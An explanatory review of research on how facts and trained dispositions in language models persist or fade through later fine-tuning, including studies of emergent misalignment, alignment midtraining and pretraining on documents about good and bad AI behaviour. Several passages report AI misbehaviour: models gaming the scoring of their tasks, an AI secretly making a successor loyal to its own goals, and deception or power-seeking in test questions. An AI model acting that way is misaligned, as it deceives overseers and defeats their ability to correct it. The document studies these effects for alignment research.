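Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, compared how well memorized items survive training on many kinds of later data. They first trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, until it had memorized one of three sets of 2,000 items. One set paired random eight-character keys with random values, and the other two were questions from the trivia benchmarks PopQA and TriviaQA that the model could not already answer. To provoke as much forgetting as possible, they then trained the model on another dataset until it had nearly memorized that too. Ordinary fine-tuning should therefore cause less forgetting.

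On average, later training on facts harmed recall more than later training on chat, code or math. LAMA, a benchmark of simple facts, did the most harm. After training on it, the model recalled only 2% of the random pairs, 8% of the PopQA answers and 4% of the TriviaQA answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that similar tasks interfere more with each other, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' earlier finding that closely related facts compete.

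There were exceptions. After training on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the model recalled 19% of the PopQA answers and 9% of the TriviaQA answers, worse than after most of the fact datasets. The 9% is doubtful, since Chen and colleagues measured 58% for TriviaQA after GSM8K in another experiment. After training on WebQA, a fact dataset, the model still recalled 73% of the PopQA answers and 69% of the TriviaQA answers. Chen and colleagues did not control for many differences between the datasets, and they advise caution about the general pattern.

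Mistral-7B, another open model, forgot much less. After training on later facts, it still recalled 83% of the answers in both trivia sets, whereas Llama recalled 46% and 38% after the same three datasets. The team trained Mistral at a fifth of Llama's learning rate, which may explain some of the difference. But Mistral recalled only 15% of the random pairs, about the same as Llama. Associations unconnected to anything else the model knows seem to be the most easily forgotten.

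They also tested whether adding unrelated text to the training data could protect the old facts. For every example of the task, they added two examples of either random English words or generic documents. The table shows Llama's average recall of the first set after later training.

| Added text | Random pairs, after facts | Random pairs, after chat, code or math | PopQA, after facts | PopQA, after chat, code or math | TriviaQA, after facts | TriviaQA, after chat, code or math |
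|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 39% | 47% | 58% | 40% | 58% |
| Random words while learning the old facts | 29% | 78% | 54% | 72% | 51% | 68% |
| Generic text during the later training | 28% | 30% | 86% | 72% | 91% | 56% |
| Both | 53% | 61% | 85% | 74% | 89% | 62% |

Generic text during later training helped most when that training consisted of facts. It contains none of the old answers, so it cannot have worked by repeating them. Chen and colleagues explain it using a first-order approximation:

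L(θ_B; D_A) − L(θ_A; D_A) ≈ −η ∇L(θ_A; D_B) · ∇L(θ_A; D_A)

The left side is the increase in loss on the old data D_A when one step of size η on the new data D_B moves the weights from θ_A to θ_B. The loss increases when the gradients on the two datasets point in opposing directions, and adding suitable text to D_B can reduce this conflict. The approximation is only a rough guide to the paper's own experiment, because a model that has fully memorized the old facts has a gradient close to zero on them. Most of the forgetting must therefore come from terms that the approximation leaves out.

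The common shift is another possible explanation. Generic text has varied continuations, so training on it should counteract a general push towards the new answers. Adding random words to later training on facts made forgetting worse, perhaps because random words give the model no ordinary text to predict.

Adding generic text to later training does not always improve recall. The team also tested facts the model knew before any of this training. Adding generic text raised recall of known PopQA answers from 27% to 56% when later training used LAMA, but lowered it from 18% to 5% when later training used a set of competition math problems.

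### Repeated statements and varied examples

O'Neill and colleagues studied how the wording of training data affects facts a model learns one at a time. They taught Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, twenty invented facts in sequence, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. One version of the training repeated a single sentence per fact in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, applications to a situation, and contrasts with the common belief the fact contradicts.

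Immediately after training, models trained on repeated statements could often state a fact but not use it. Their lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than their strict accuracy. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Longer training on the repeated statement did not reliably improve a model's ability to use the fact. Training on 24 differently worded recall questions and restatements reduced the gap from 27 points to 5, even though none of them were examples of applying the fact.

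The difference was larger after training on all twenty facts. Strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the results were 3% and 37%.

This could be because the varied examples stored each fact more securely or because they did less damage to the earlier facts. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues trained models on one original fact and then on the same ten later facts, choosing repeated statements or varied examples independently for each stage. When the later facts used repeated statements, strict accuracy on the original fact was 9% if the model had learned it from repeated statements and 8% if it had learned it from varied examples. When the later facts used varied examples, the accuracies were 48% and 44%. The type of training for the later facts made a difference of about 38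 percentage points, while the type for the original fact made no clear difference.

In this experiment, varied wording protected facts learned earlier but did not make a fact taught that way more durable. In the pretraining experiment by Chang and colleagues, though, paraphrased passages faded somewhat more slowly than exact copies. The pretraining data may have been varied enough to do little damage to either, so that a small difference in how the model stored them could show.

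There is stronger evidence that variety helps a model learn a fact in the first place. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on 95% web text and 5% invented material. Question answering improved least when the invented material was structured lists of facts, and more when it was varied documents such as news articles and blog posts. With a much larger share of invented material, the models seemed only to memorize the text word for word. The study did not measure forgetting, and some of its results suggest the models may have learned the general character of the fictional material as well as individual facts.

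It is still uncertain why varied examples do less damage. O'Neill and colleagues point out that 24 steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes cause more forgetting. The common shift could also explain the difference. When the model trains on one sentence repeatedly, every error pushes in the same direction, whereas errors from examples with different wordings and answers can partly cancel. O'Neill and colleagues did not test this explanation.

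One method pushes successive updates into separate directions in the weights. In a test, it reduced the overlap between updates but did not clearly improve accuracy on the earlier facts, perhaps because the updates overlapped little to begin with.

The training method also mattered. In distillation, the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. With the same varied prompts, strict accuracy on the earlier facts was 13% when the model trained on answers written by the copy, and 27% or 31%, depending on the objective, when it trained on answers it had generated itself. Supervised fine-tuning on the varied examples reached 46%.

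### When a wrong answer does not mean the fact is gone

O'Neill and colleagues checked whether the forgotten facts had left any trace. They took the facts from repeated-statement training for which the model failed every question (54 cases across three runs) and measured the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact. A median of 69% of the increase in log-probability from the original training remained.

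Of the model's 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 contained material from a fact it had learned later. The paper's main text attributes this material to the newest fact, but its appendix counts material from any later fact, so the data do not show that the most recent one was the main source. Either way, one would expect this pattern if the model still stored the earlier answers but gave material from later facts instead.

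The 69% is weak evidence on its own because it depends on a single sentence per fact and has no matched control. General damage to the model is another concern, since its average score on a small set of other benchmarks fell from 81% to 62% after twenty facts with varied examples. It still reached 77% strict accuracy when the invented facts were in the prompt, so it had not simply stopped understanding the questions. However, O'Neill and colleagues ran those checks on the varied-example models, and almost all of the completely forgotten facts came from the other group.

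Replay gives more direct evidence that a model can still store facts it fails to recall. After later training on chat, code and math, Llama recalled an average of 40% of the random pairs that Chen and colleagues had taught it. When they mixed 1% of those pairs into the later training, average recall was 74%. The replayed pairs contain no information about the other 99%, so the model must have stored many pairs that it could not otherwise retrieve. Replay helped less when the later training taught other facts. Mixing in 10% of the pairs raised recall after training on LAMA facts only from 2% to 13%.

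An experiment by Palit and colleagues on a small network suggests why replay has limits. Replaying 16 of the network's 128 old facts throughout fine-tuning raised the lowest recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. The replayed facts counteracted the common shift but did little about the drift, which differs for every fact.

Removing the shift altogether, by blocking the shared direction at every step, had the same limitation. Recall of the old facts never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45% of them, compared with 51% without the intervention. Either way, the drift had made the network forget about half of the old facts.

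## Why might a disposition outlast a fact, and why might it be easier to overwrite?

A model learns an invented fact from a few training examples, and almost nothing in later training reinforces it. A disposition can get much more reinforcement. A developer who wants a model to admit its mistakes can write thousands of documents in which AI systems admit theirs, set them in hospitals, law firms and chat windows, and expect ordinary text to supply more examples. On this reasoning, the disposition should fade more slowly than the fact.

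The same breadth could also make a disposition easier to overwrite. Ordinary text seldom contradicts a given fact because it seldom mentions the subject. No web page claims that Zorvathine melts when heated, for example. But nearly all later data shows some kind of conduct. People in novels, forum arguments and customer emails often admit mistakes or hide them, and each example can strengthen or weaken the disposition. The case for persistence also combines several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

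### Many consistent documents

Suppose many training documents teach the same lesson, and each document's update to the weights has a part that all the documents share and an equally large part that is unique to it. After n documents, the shared parts add up to n times their original size. The unique parts point in unrelated directions, so they add up to only about √n times. After 3,000 documents, the shared lesson would be about 55 times as strong as the combined unique parts. The same would be true of a fact as of a disposition, but few facts have that many documents behind them.

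Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used this kind of redundancy to teach Llama 3.1 8B compassion towards animals. They wrote about 3,000 synthetic documents, drawing at random from lists of 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, 8 document types and 7 styles of reasoning. Phrases such as "welfare considerations" recurred throughout. The documents presented concern for welfare as part of competent decision-making, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. On 26 questions about animal welfare, the model scored 77%, against 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. The documents contained about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the question-and-answer pairs only 0.19 million, so the gap may come from volume as much as from format.

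Consistent documents reinforce each other just as well when they oppose a disposition. In the dispatcher experiment, a small set of examples that all favored profit overwrote most of the charter-following. Later data can undo the effect of the early documents without outnumbering them if it bears more directly on the behavior.

### Varied wording

A model that learns a disposition from many phrasings and situations does not depend on any one of them. Safety training provides direct evidence that this variety helps. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* compares four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B were trained on each set and then on unsafe answers. Among models at the same level of safety, those trained on narrower data lost it faster, including when the second stage used general instructions unrelated to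 safety.

The paper has an explanation for this. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of tokens that the new data uses more often than the model does, and lowers the probability of tokens that the model uses more often than the data. In the simplest version of the theory, the change in the probability S of a safe answer, at one token position, is proportional to

S(1 − S) · [ −S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ bᵢ² + Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) pᵢ ]

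Here aᵢ is the probability of token i among the model's safe answers, bᵢ is its probability among the unsafe ones, and pᵢ is its frequency in the new data. The last term is the push from the new data. The first term pulls a safe model back towards where it started, and is larger when the safe answers are more alike. For example, Σ aᵢ² is 1 if every safe answer begins with the same word, and 0.1 if ten opening words are equally likely. The researchers could not measure these quantities in a full-size model, so their experiments show only that the behavior fits the theory.

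The evidence that varied examples make learning more durable is weaker for facts. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, varied examples did not make a newly taught fact more durable. In a 1-billion-parameter model, Chang and colleagues found that paraphrased passages faded more slowly than exact copies late in pretraining, but not at the middle checkpoint. Breadth can also make a disposition easier to overwrite, because later examples from any of the many situations it governs can revise it, whereas very little later text concerns one person's birthplace.

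### Storage shared with much else

A model has to represent cruelty, flattery and honesty to predict novels, court reports and forum posts. If a disposition uses those same representations, later training cannot easily destroy it without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Losing a fact about one invented person would not make those predictions worse.

Research on persona vectors tests part of this claim. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted such vectors from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. At each checkpoint, the model continued descriptions of a character called Alex, who either had the trait or had its opposite. The vector is the difference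 between the average activations in the two cases:

v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite)

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait. Vectors that had this effect appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the model after all of its post-training. Steering towards evil reached its full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The directions also changed, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

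This is good evidence that the model represents traits early and keeps the representations, but much weaker evidence that dispositions last. Post-training changed how strongly the vectors could bring out each trait, and most of the reduction came from preference training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compare this to adjusting the volume. Developers care about that volume because a disposition is a rate of behavior. A model can keep an excellent representation of sycophancy while becoming much less sycophantic. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that vectors for evil taken before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect after post-training.

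*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives further evidence of sharing. It identified the direction that marks the assistant's character in two post-trained models, then added it to the activations of the corresponding base models, which tended to write as helpful kinds of people. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant largely from human characters the model already represents.

A change to a shared representation can alter behavior in many contexts at once. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced much of this to a "toxic persona" feature, a recurring pattern in the activations that predicted whether a model would become misaligned. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless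 examples restored good behavior. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered individual features in four open models, which raised the misalignment of well-behaved models to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models back almost to normal.

How completely dispositions share storage is less clear:

- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the harm spreads unevenly across questions. They could partly predict where it would appear from the model's activations before the narrow training.
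- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play distinct characters, so the change is more than a shift along one direction.
- In a toy setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that bad behavior on a hard task spread further when pretraining had contained more of it. Relative to the effect on the trained task, the spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task it barely changed.

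The speed of these reversals may also be partly an artifact of response length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then appeared to realign it with just 40 examples of safe advice. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid realignment disappeared when the lengths were made similar. This weakens the claim that a handful of examples can change shared features more than it weakens the case that those features exist, because the steering results do not depend on response length.

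### Rehearsal by ordinary text

Later training text can also give a model unplanned practice at a disposition. For example, web text contains many examples of patient teaching, which can reinforce a model's patience with beginners. Besides restoring what the model has lost, such practice may slow later forgetting. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, trained small image-recognition networks on ten tasks in turn, mixing practice on the old tasks into each new one. At several points they copied a network and trained the copy on the new task alone. The more often the network had practiced a task, the more slowly the copy forgot it.

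Training on ordinary text, however, supports dispositions that are common in that text and weakens those that are rare. Developers have little reason to write thousands of documents about a disposition that models already learn well from the web, so the dispositions they choose to install are probably those with the least support in ordinary text. Honesty when a lie would be easier is a plausible example.

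Ordinary text may do little to strengthen or weaken a disposition. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated their misalignment features, and found stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and responses based on the same content did. So a model can be trained on many descriptions of bad conduct without adopting it, and training on example assistant replies is the more serious threat. The result also gives less reason to expect that good conduct in ordinary text will keep an assistant good.

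### Post-training that does not target the disposition

Developers choose post-training data to fix the problems they notice. If a disposition never affects the answers they select or reward, the training should not push against it. For instance, the charter-trained dispatcher mostly kept following its charter when the fine-tuning examples did not favor profit.

Most assistant data is less neutral than those examples. Every reply shows some degree of candor, deference or caution, even if the developer selected it for its code or grammar. Interference can also damage a disposition that the new data does not address. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose animal compassion partly because ordinary alignment training gives it so little attention, but their document-trained model still lost its advantage after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction data. Their document set was small compared with what a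 large developer could produce, and they acknowledge that industrial post-training is also far larger. Neglect therefore protects a disposition from deliberate correction, but unrelated training can still wash it out.

### A simple model of dose and decay

How much should a developer gain from ten times as many documents? The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any experiment. Let s be the strength of a disposition, measured so that s = 0 means the model shows it no more than a matched control, and a negative s means it leans the other way. Time t is in units of 100 billion tokens of later training. Then

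ds/dt = −s + r − c

The term −s stands for interference, which removes a fixed proportion of the remaining strength in each unit of time. Support from later data adds r, and contrary data subtracts c. If r and c stay constant, the solution is

s(t) = (r − c) + (s₀ − (r − c)) · e^(−t)

where s₀ is the strength at the end of early training. Over time, s approaches r − c whatever the starting value. If support exceeds contrary data by 5, a start of 50 has fallen to 5.3 after five units and a start of 500 has fallen to 8.3. The early documents then matter only for a while, and the later data sets the final level.

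Suppose contrary data slightly outweighs support, so that r − c = −1. The disposition's strength then reaches zero at t = ln(s₀ + 1). A starting strength of 50 lasts ln 51 = 3.9 units, or about 390 billion tokens, and a starting strength of 500 lasts ln 501 = 6.2 units. Ten times the early dose therefore adds only 2.3 units, and the next tenfold increase adds another 2.3. For a fact that later text neither supports nor denies, r and c are both zero. If its starting strength is 50, it still has a strength of about 1 after 3.9 units. It keeps shrinking after that but never turns into its opposite, whereas the disposition's strength becomes negative.

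Under a power law, the strength falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly:

s(t) = s₀ · (1 + t)^(−0.5)

To compare the two curves, suppose there is no support and no contrary data, and ask when the strength falls to 1.

| Starting strength | Exponential decay: units until strength is 1 | Power-law decay: units until strength is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 99 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9,999 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 999,999 |

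With exponential decay, a hundredfold dose triples the time. With power-law decay, it multiplies the time by about ten thousand, and the last entry corresponds to far more text than any model trains on. How much redundancy helps therefore depends on the shape of the curve. If decay is exponential, a developer should put less effort into adding early documents than into keeping r above c later.

The evidence does not settle which curve forgetting follows. Davidson and Mozer fitted both curves to the first half of their forgetting data and tested them on the second half. The power law fitted the first half much better, but the exponential predicted the second half better on average, though in only 24 of 45 cases. They also tested only small image networks. The logarithmic decline that Chang and colleagues found for facts would reach zero after a finite number of steps, and if that number does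 not depend on the dose, redundancy cannot postpone complete loss. Tirumala and colleagues instead found that retention of memorized text leveled off, in which case even a modest dose could have a lasting effect.

*Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) gives more direct evidence on how much a large dose helps. Text that a model had learned more intensively started with an advantage, but less intensively learned text tended to catch up as pretraining continued. Only very intensive early learning left a lasting gap, which was larger for easier text. Exponential decay predicts the catching up but not the lasting gap.

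The model also assumes that ten times as many documents produce ten times the strength, which is unlikely once the language model has learned their content well. It keeps the decay rate fixed, although Davidson and Mozer's networks forgot more slowly after more practice. If spaced repetition slows decay in language models too, spreading the documents over training could improve retention more than adding documents.

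### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the size of a dataset determines how well its effects hold up, whereas the simple model treats all earlier training alike. The argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a better predictor can encode text in fewer bits. Training a model on several datasets is then like building one compressor for all of them. Its capacity is limited, and the largest dataset has the most influence on the probabilities it stores.

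Suppose D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is a much smaller alignment dataset, and D₃ is a still smaller amount of further data. Ji and colleagues derive that, as D₃ grows, the model's fit to each of the first two datasets changes in inverse proportion to its size:

|D₁| · Δ₁ ∝ |D₂| · Δ₂

where Δ is the change in fit. They call the effect elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the softer spring further. With the amounts of data that Tice and colleagues used, the fit to the fine-tuning data would change on the order of a hundred times as fast as the fit to the web text.

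This supports early training only up to a point. According to the derivation, a dataset's size protects it, and a set of synthetic documents is small compared with the corpus around it. Elasticity should help an early disposition if the rest of the pretraining text also supports it. Otherwise, later training should easily overwrite the documents' effect too.

A more basic weakness of the derivation as an account of forgetting is that it describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so it ignores the order of training. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with the same parameters for each. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main theoretical limitation.

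They tested elasticity in two ways. For "resistance", the claim that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behavior, they saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and collected each one's answers to held-out prompts. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and the reverse. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. This is consistent with a pull towards the pretrained state, but the two directions use different target texts, and an earlier checkpoint's answers may be easier to predict.

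Researchers tested "rebound", the claim that more deeply aligned models revert faster, by training Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favorable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but fell faster and ended up lower. The decline slowed as the models approached their pretrained behavior. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

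Ordinary exponential decay would explain the faster fall, since the rate of decline is proportional to the current level. It would not explain why the models that started higher ended lower, because under simple exponential decay two dispositions that face the same later data keep their order. If the reversal is robust, extra alignment training of this kind leaves a model less aligned after training on contrary data than it would have been without the extra training.

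Later work supports only part of the elasticity account. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, models also returned quickly to their starting behavior, however long the first stage of training had lasted. But among models whose scores had returned to the same level, those with a longer first stage relearned the behavior faster. Elasticity alone cannot account for this, because a spring that has returned to its resting length behaves the same however far it was stretched. Models trained to be misaligned also returned to normal after a few steps on harmless data. Ji and colleagues likewise found reversion in both directions when they reversed the order of their own data.

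These experiments show that small amounts of fine-tuning are fragile in either direction. They did not test whether a disposition instilled during pretraining is durable. Ji and colleagues say that cost prevented them from testing elasticity over the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

### The view that pretraining matters little

AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, takes nearly the opposite view of what early text contributes. It considers pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and expects post-training to matter much more. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* presents this view in response to critics who fear that stories about dangerous AI will teach models to behave that way.

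Their main example is Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They argue that it behaves like the helpful character its developer trained it to be, not like the robots of science fiction. It also shows an interest in animal welfare that is uncommon in internet text. They attribute behavior its developers did not intend, such as flattering users, to what post-training rewarded. They also expect training on hard tasks with checkable answers to push models to succeed by any means, even though the tasks seem neutral. On this view, the contrary data c in the simple model will grow without anyone choosing to add it.

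Some of this is speculative. AI Futures cites an analysis suggesting that reasoning-focused post-training would grow from 1–10% of computing power to half of it by 2026, but says it knows of no formal argument that a share of computing power equals a share of a model's values. The example of Claude is also not decisive. It shows that post-training can select a helpful character, but the work on the assistant's direction in base models suggests that pretraining supplied much of that character.

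AI Futures also points to a 2025 experiment in which Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude on documents claiming either that Claude constantly games the scoring of its tasks or that it never does. Training on the first kind made Claude more likely to game its scoring. Every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behavior then reduced the effect sharply, although a slight increase remained in one condition. AI Futures adds that the documents came in a separate fine-tuning stage, where they stood out more than stories scattered through a pretraining corpus would.

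That last point counts more against stray stories on the web than against deliberate midtraining, which also concentrates its documents in a separate stage. AI Futures accepts that the principle could work in a good direction, and suggests that anyone who believes in it should train models on a million stories of AIs behaving well.

A reader of the essay objected that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining when a situation is far enough outside what post-training covered. If so, the early documents would appear overwritten in a test on familiar requests but would still shape the model's behavior in situations that no one had demonstrated. Baines and colleagues want alignment midtraining to work in those situations.

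## Do dispositions planted before post-training survive it?

Several teams have trained a model on documents meant to give it a disposition, put it through post-training, and compared it with a model that had similar post-training without those documents. Some found that most of the effect lasted. Others found almost nothing left, at least on the tests closest to real use. Differences in the documents, the later training and the tests help explain the disagreement.

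### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Tice and colleagues found one of the largest lasting effects. They began with 2,671 of their two-option questions, which a language model had written from articles and podcasts about AI safety. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

For each question, language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar position acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents imitated news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the other option. A second set of 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents.

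The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text, totaling 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. Before post-training, a model without them chose the misaligned action on 45% of the first set of questions, compared with 9% for a model trained on the good examples and 51% for one trained on the bad examples. On the textbook questions the rates were 40%, 6% and 40%, so only the good examples affected answers to new questions. Ordinary web text about AI also had an effect, since a model trained on almost none of it chose the misaligned action on 31% of the first set.

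All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. A small part of the data for this training concerned safety, mainly how to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, and little of it dealt with deception or power-seeking. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the first set of questions. It includes models that received the documents only late in training.

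| Synthetic documents | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, "You are an AI assistant" | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Good examples, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Good examples, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
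| Good examples, very end only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Bad examples, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad examples, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Bad examples, very end only | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

With the prompt that asks for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model trained on good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model without documents. Calculating retention requires similar prompts before and after post-training. The base models' prompts began by telling them they were an AI, so the closest post-training prompt is "You are an AI assistant". On that comparison, the good examples lowered the misaligned rate by 35.5 percentage points before post-training and 28.6 after, a retention of 81%. With no system prompt, retention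 is 61%.

Pretraining is expensive, so the team trained each model only once, and their error estimates cover variation between prompt wordings but not between training runs. Ordinary training can also produce a similar score. OLMo 2 7B, which is about the same size and never saw these documents, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt.

The test is narrow because a model could answer a two-option question by recalling what AIs do in the documents it has read, which is closer to knowing a fact than to having a disposition. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for more realistic tests, in which a model must carry out the action.

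### Early, late or throughout

If dispositions fade as memorized text does, documents from early in pretraining should have little effect by the end. To study timing, Tice and colleagues gave some models only 500 million synthetic tokens, about a tenth of the full amount. One group received them spread across midtraining, and another received them afterwards, in a final stage of one billion tokens that was half synthetic text and half replay.

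Before post-training, the model that received good examples only at the very end chose the misaligned action 0.9% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the model that had seen ten times as many documents throughout. Post-training removed that advantage. Without a system prompt, the rates were then 15.2% and 13.2%, a difference too small to mean much with one training run each.

This is partly what one would expect from forgetting. Documents seen late in training produce a strong effect that fades quickly, while documents spread throughout training produce a weaker effect that fades less. On the prompt "You are an AI assistant", retention was 61% for the late documents and 81% for the spread-out ones.

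But the extra 5 billion tokens improved the final score very little. Either the model forgot most of what it learned from the early documents, or it learned nothing from them that it did not also learn from the later ones. The second explanation has some support, because models usually came close to their final scores early in midtraining, after seeing only part of the documents. The study cannot separate the two explanations because it had no model that received the documents only early in pretraining, like the Hubble models that saw their inserted passages only in the first quarter.

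The models that received documents only in midtraining had the worst results of the three schedules after post-training, although their good examples were the same as those in the final stage. This held for all four system prompts, and also for a parallel set of models trained on data without ordinary AI discussion. The model that received documents throughout training had a similar midtraining dose plus 5 billion earlier tokens. It scored slightly worse than the midtraining-only model before post-training (9.2% against 6.0%) but much better afterwards (13.2% against 24.2%).

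So the early documents may have left something that the first test did not detect, such as the resistance to later change that Davidson and Mozer's image networks gained through practice. This does not explain why the final-stage model also did well. Its documents made up half of the text in that stage rather than 1%, and that higher concentration may have mattered.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead varied when safety data entered pretraining. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the safety data at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. Until the safety data began, the models saw only web text rated as safe. The safety data included harmful web text rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. For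 some models, they also marked harmful passages with a special tag.

They then instruction-tuned the models and fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Earlier studies had found that even fine-tuning unrelated to safety can weaken refusals. At each stage they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

With ordinary sampling, the safest models before the math training were those whose safety data began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. Timing mattered most after the math training. The paper's main text gives about 20% as the best starting point, while the results caption lists both 0% and 20% as the better choices. The model that started at 60% seems to have lost some of its advantage, which is weak evidence that earlier safety data lasts better. When the model instead used the harmful-content tag to discard risky continuations as it wrote, starting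 at 0% worked best at every stage.

An earlier start also meant more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, since the 0% model had the most and was not the safest under ordinary sampling. They suggest that a model may first need to learn language and general knowledge for safety training to build on. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Their schedules also kept safety data in the mix from its introduction until the end of pretraining, so the results don't show how much of an early dose's effect would survive without later safety data.

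*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the possibility that timing effects like these resemble critical periods in vision, when early experience shapes an ability in ways that later experience cannot fully replace. Tice and colleagues' results do not fit this well, because a small dose at the end nearly matched a large dose throughout.

### Bad examples that left a model better behaved

The results for the models trained on bad examples throughout are harder to explain. Before post-training, these models chose the misaligned action more often than the baseline model, which was trained without the documents. After post-training, they chose it less often than the baseline (26.9% against 34.9% with no system prompt). This reversal appeared under every system prompt and on the textbook questions. Models that saw the bad examples only late in training stayed worse than the baseline.

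The retention formula gives about −130% for the first case. The exact percentage means little because the original effect was only 6 points, but the effect did change sign in this run. Simple forgetting, in which post-training removes part of an installed effect, cannot explain the reversal.

Tice and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that post-training can target undesirable behavior more easily when the pretraining data includes undesirable text. A model that represents deception clearly may learn more readily to avoid it. The bad examples also described the aligned option and why the AI rejected it, so they gave the model a lot of text about both choices.

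Post-training may not be the whole explanation, because the change began before it. During the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the misaligned rate fell substantially for the model trained on bad examples throughout, although the share of bad examples in its data stayed the same. Tice and colleagues checked their setup and found no obvious mistake. A model trained on billions of tokens of such documents may come to treat them as a separate genre that has less influence on how it answers other prompts, but they did not test this.

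### Neutral and harmful training afterwards

Tice and colleagues also continued training the models after post-training, using 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python coding conversations, with no data chosen for its effect on alignment. The models kept roughly the rates they had at the end of post-training. Elasticity, the tendency described earlier for models to return to their pretrained behavior, predicts that each model should drift back towards its score before post-training, but none did.

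The team's first public draft had reported the opposite. After about 120 million tokens of such training, the model without synthetic documents and the one trained on bad examples returned to their earlier rates of misalignment, while the model trained on good examples and the one trained on data with almost no text about AI stayed aligned. The team withdrew its interpretation after the longer run, on a slightly different mix of data, did not reproduce the result. The published appendix therefore does not support the idea that good pretraining gives a model safe behavior to fall back on when post-training wears off.

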